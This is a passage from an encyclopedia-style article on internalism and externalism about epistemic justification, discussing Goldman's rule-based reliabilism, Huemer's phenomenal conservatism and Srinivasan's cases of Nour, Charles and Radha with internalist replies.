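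Fumerton finds such answers unsatisfying because someone who wonders whether her most basic beliefs are likely to be true learns little from hearing that they are justified *if* they meet some outside condition. She will still want to know whether they meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with Armstrong's remark that a good definition of an albino may be useless for finding albinos. Similarly, an account of what justification is need not help anyone find out which of her beliefs are justified.

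This answers Fumerton better than it answers Huemer, because Huemer isn't objecting that Susan can't find out which of her two beliefs is justified.

### Goldman's rules

Goldman found a way to give truth a role without asking people to follow facts they can't detect. In *The Internalist Conception of Justification* (1980), he asked what makes an instruction about what to believe right. He had in mind instructions that tell a person which attitude to take based on her own states, such as her beliefs, her visual experience and what she seems to remember. An internalist can accept instructions like these. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman thought internalists must also hold that people can discover by reflection whether an instruction is right. Reflection won't reveal this if an instruction is right because it leads to the truth more often than not. Goldman argued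 that other accounts of rightness fail too, and concluded that externalism was the only option left.

Alvin Goldman's 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition* gives a theory of justification with two levels. A belief is justified if a right system of rules permits it, and a system of rules is right if following it would produce a high enough proportion of true beliefs. For example, sailors who expect storms after a red sky at dawn need only look at the sky to follow their rule, but whether the rule is good depends on how often storms follow.

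The two levels help with an objection from the philosopher John Pollock, who argues in *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* that norms which mention a method's actual reliability could not direct anyone's thinking. Goldman's rules needn't mention reliability, since reliability matters only to which rules are right.

Goldman's theory also explains why appearances should count. Huemer defends the rule that people may believe what seems true by arguing that it is the most natural rule. Goldman can add that people who follow it will mostly believe truths, whereas people who believed whatever seemed false would mostly believe falsehoods. He can explain finer distinctions the same way. If clear appearances are right 95 times in 100 and blurred ones 60, a good rule will permit more confidence in the clear ones.

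Huemer could answer that phenomenal conservatism needs no deeper explanation. He could also point out that Goldman's argument against internalists doesn't apply to him, because he never required people to be able to discover by reflection why a principle is correct. But that leaves him with a principle that holds even where appearances mostly mislead, and the only benefit he can claim for following it there is that it makes sense from the person's point of view.

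How the argument from indiscernible beliefs affects Goldman's theory depends on what the rules mention. If they mention only how clear and firm an appearance is and how well it fits with others, they treat Susan's dog and her unicorn alike, and she has no Absurd Speech to give. Yet her mental duplicate, in a world where the same rules mostly lead to truths, could be justified when she isn't. In *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition*, Huemer expects that such a difference could also arise within one person, but Goldman's theory with these rules is an exception.

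The exception implies that demon victims' beliefs are unjustified, as simple reliabilism does. Goldman can avoid this by testing the rules in the same circumstances for everyone. But then two people to whom everything seems the same never differ in justification, so the theory counts as Appearance Internalism by Huemer's definition, even though truth explains why appearances justify beliefs.

Rules this general also waste good information. If half of Susan's beliefs come from clairvoyance, which is right 95 times in 100, and half from her senses, which are never right, fewer than half of her beliefs are true. A rule that lets her trust both sources would therefore be wrong, and even her clairvoyant beliefs would be unjustified. Goldman could use separate rules for the two sources, since Susan can tell which one she is using, and more of her beliefs would then be true. But she would again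 be trusting one source and not the other without any reason she could give.

The same problem affects attempts to combine reliabilism with the view that justification depends on evidence. Goldman discusses one such attempt, by Juan Comesaña, in *Toward a Synthesis of Reliabilism and Evidentialism*. Roughly, Comesaña holds that a justified belief must rest on evidence, and that forming that type of belief on that type of evidence must be reliable. If we sort evidence finely enough to separate reliable sources from unreliable ones, we will sometimes separate sources that seem equally good to the person who has them.

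### Nour, Charles and Radha

Amia Srinivasan's *Radical Externalism* (2020) defends externalism with realistic cases instead of a general theory. In the first, Nour leaves a dinner convinced that her host is racist because she has unconsciously picked up cues she can't name. In the second, Charles, a working-class man who is good at noticing classism, notices several classist incidents as a new fellow of an Oxford college. The Master of the college, whom he trusts and who is also from a working-class family, tells him that he is being oversensitive. Charles still believes that the college is classist, and he is right. In the third, Radha lives in a village in India where everyone she knows thinks that a disobedient wife deserves to be beaten. Her husband beats her, and after careful thought she has concluded that she deserves it.

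Each case resembles one that internalists have used against externalism:

| Srinivasan's case | Her verdict | The familiar case | The usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nour can't explain her reliable sense of who is racist | Justified | Norman can't explain his reliable clairvoyance | Unjustified |
| Charles rejects a trusted person's misleading testimony | Justified | Mary sees a red sculpture and ignores a gallery assistant who falsely says that it only looks red | Unjustified |
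| Radha reasons carefully but everyone around her is wrong | Unjustified | A brain in a vat reasons carefully from misleading experiences | Justified |

Srinivasan argues that internalists can't rely on the familiar cases unless they find a relevant difference between the members of each pair, or explain why we should distrust our reactions to her cases. She attributes the contrast to the *bad ideology* that Nour, Charles and Radha live with, meaning widespread false beliefs that support a system of oppression. In such cases, she thinks, we care less about whether a person is to blame for her belief and more about whether the system has cut her off from the truth.

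Political sympathy may distort these verdicts, but Srinivasan argues that it can't fully explain them, and gives a case that goes against her own politics. She asks us to suppose that abortion is wrong, and that Thomas, who has grown up among people who all defend it, is sensitive to this fact and won't be talked out of his belief. She thinks his belief would be justified. She adds that sympathy may also affect verdicts about the familiar cases. Jennifer Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar found in 2013 that people who scored higher on measures of empathy were more willing to call the characters in sceptical cases justified.

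### How internalists answer

Wolfgang Schwarz agrees with all of Srinivasan's verdicts but denies that the paired cases are alike. In *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, he argues that Norman has strong reason to distrust his hunch, because people normally learn where distant politicians are through their eyes and ears. Nour has no such reason, since people often pick up on things they can't put into words. To show that ideology isn't what matters, Schwarz supposes that the host isn't racist but has Asperger's, which Nour unconsciously recognises because her brother has it too, and her belief still seems justified. BonJour stipulates that Norman has no evidence against his clairvoyance. Schwarz finds this hard to imagine, but when he does, he no longer thinks Norman is unjustified.

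Schwarz uses probabilities to separate Charles from Mary. Both begin 99.9 per cent sure, but they should react differently to what they hear. A gallery assistant would hardly ever say that a red sculpture was white. Suppose that he would do so once in 1,000 times, and that he would say it nine times in ten if the sculpture really were white. Mary's confidence that it is red should then fall to about 53 per cent. Charles, however, already thinks that the Master was wrong to assure him that the college was free of classism. If he thinks the Master would deny the problem nine times in ten when it was real, the new denial should leave him about 99.9 per cent sure. (Only the 99.9 per cent figures come from Schwarz.)

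Johnson King (*Radical Internalism*, 2020) shares Srinivasan's politics but rejects her conclusion. She describes Alice, a white woman, who senses that Liam, a Black colleague, speaks to her in a sexist way. Liam denies it and says that people often see Black men as aggressive whatever they do. Alice dismisses this because she is certain that things must be as they seem to her. Johnson King thinks Alice's belief is poorly justified even if Liam is sexist and Alice has reliably detected it. Johnson King considers this case more realistic than that of Charles because real people are often privileged in some ways and disadvantaged in others.

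She offers a similar choice about Nour. If Nour has some idea, however vague, that experience has made her good at noticing racism, internalists can count this in her favour. If Nour has no such idea, and the thought just pops into her head, then her belief no longer seems very well justified.

An internalist could also say that Nour has knowledge without justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a traditional example of people who can reliably sort male chicks from female ones without knowing how. Some philosophers conclude that such people know which chicks are male but aren't justified in their beliefs. Srinivasan argues that Nour's belief must be justified because Nour would lose knowledge by giving it up. But Srinivasan assumes that knowledge requires justification, which this internalist would deny.

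Others will say that Nour has more evidence than she can report, since she saw and heard her host all evening. Srinivasan answers that in her version of the case, Nour never consciously experiences the telling cues. She then supposes that Nour does experience them, and imagines a second woman with the same conscious experiences whose host is merely awkward. Srinivasan's intuition is that this second woman's belief isn't justified. If so, the experiences alone can't justify Nour's belief.

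Johnson King argues that Radha's case isn't like the brain in a vat, because an ordinary person can have the same experiences as the brain and have true beliefs, whereas nobody exactly like Radha deserves to be beaten. Srinivasan replies that people can have evidence for something that could not possibly be true. For example, before anyone knew what water was made of, a careful chemist with a contaminated sample could have had evidence that water wasn't H2O.

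Johnson King accepts that Radha's belief may be fairly well justified if she has examined it as thoroughly as she can. Johnson King argues that saying so gives Radha credit for her thinking without endorsing the people who misled her. Pettigrew (2021) adds that the internalist's notion of justification can help explain how oppression works. One such explanation might be that Radha's community gives her evidence so misleading that even a reasonable person would reach the wrong conclusion.

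### Nour's two dinners

If a second host struck Nour as equally racist and a theory let her trust only one of the two convictions, she could give the Absurd Speech. Srinivasan suggests a bad source for the second conviction when she discusses internalists who think unconscious mental states can also justify beliefs. She imagines Sarah, whose unconscious mind is exactly like Nour's but has invented the cues. She thinks it quite plausible that Sarah's belief isn't justified.

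Suppose Nour dines with a racist on Friday and unconsciously picks up the signs. On Saturday she dines with someone else, and her unconscious mind invents similar signs. Both times she comes away convinced that her host is racist, with no reason to doubt it. If only Friday's belief is justified, she is entitled to believe this of one host but not the other, for no apparent reason.

It matters that Saturday's cues are invented, because a merely awkward host might set off the same sensitivity that served Nour well on Friday. In that case a reliabilist would probably call both beliefs justified, since a reliable process can produce some false beliefs. Srinivasan can deny that the belief about the awkward host is justified because she holds, like Williamson, that only true beliefs are justified.

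The sources of the two convictions explain why Nour is right about Friday's host and why this is no accident. They also explain why a friend who discovered them should take only Friday's conviction seriously. An internalist can accept all this. She already agrees that knowledge requires more than justification, and she can say that the friend has evidence Nour lacks. But the sources don't make it any more sensible for Nour, who knows nothing about them, to trust one conviction and not the other.

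If Nour's conviction is an appearance, Huemer can agree that she is justified on Friday, so our sympathy for her isn't a problem for him. Srinivasan's description makes it doubtful that the conviction is an appearance. She says that Nour has no experience of her host *as* racist, and she denies that a hunch is enough, because then everyone who believed they would win the lottery would be justified. But lottery players usually know the odds, which gives them a defeater. If Nour's conviction isn't an appearance, Huemer has to say that it gives her no justification on either evening, and that any knowledge she has on Friday doesn't require justification. He treats the two evenings alike whether or not her conviction is an appearance.

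The example therefore counts against Huemer only if we also judge that Nour is unjustified on Saturday. That seems much less obvious than the claim that she is justified on Friday, and Srinivasan states her verdicts on the awkward host's guest and on Sarah more cautiously. Like Turri's participants, we may also find it hard to set aside our knowledge of which belief is true.

Radha is a harder case for internalists, because many people will feel that something is wrong with her belief and not merely with her neighbours. But if she simply dropped it, she would have to say that it still seemed as clearly true as the other things she had learned from people she trusts, and that she had stopped believing it for no apparent reason. We want her to stop believing it for a reason she could give. Srinivasan herself says that many people in Radha's position would need more than further reflection to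 learn the truth, and suggests political engagement with others. This would help by changing how things seem to Radha, which would give her such a reason.

Johnson King argues against externalism in general that people who want to resist bad ideology need principles they can follow, and that they can't follow one that depends on facts about their own reliability that they have no way to discover. Srinivasan doesn't think every worthwhile standard must guide people in this way. She cites Aristotle, who thought that nobody could be virtuous through effort alone, without favorable circumstances, and she thinks the same is true of the most valuable things a believer can have.
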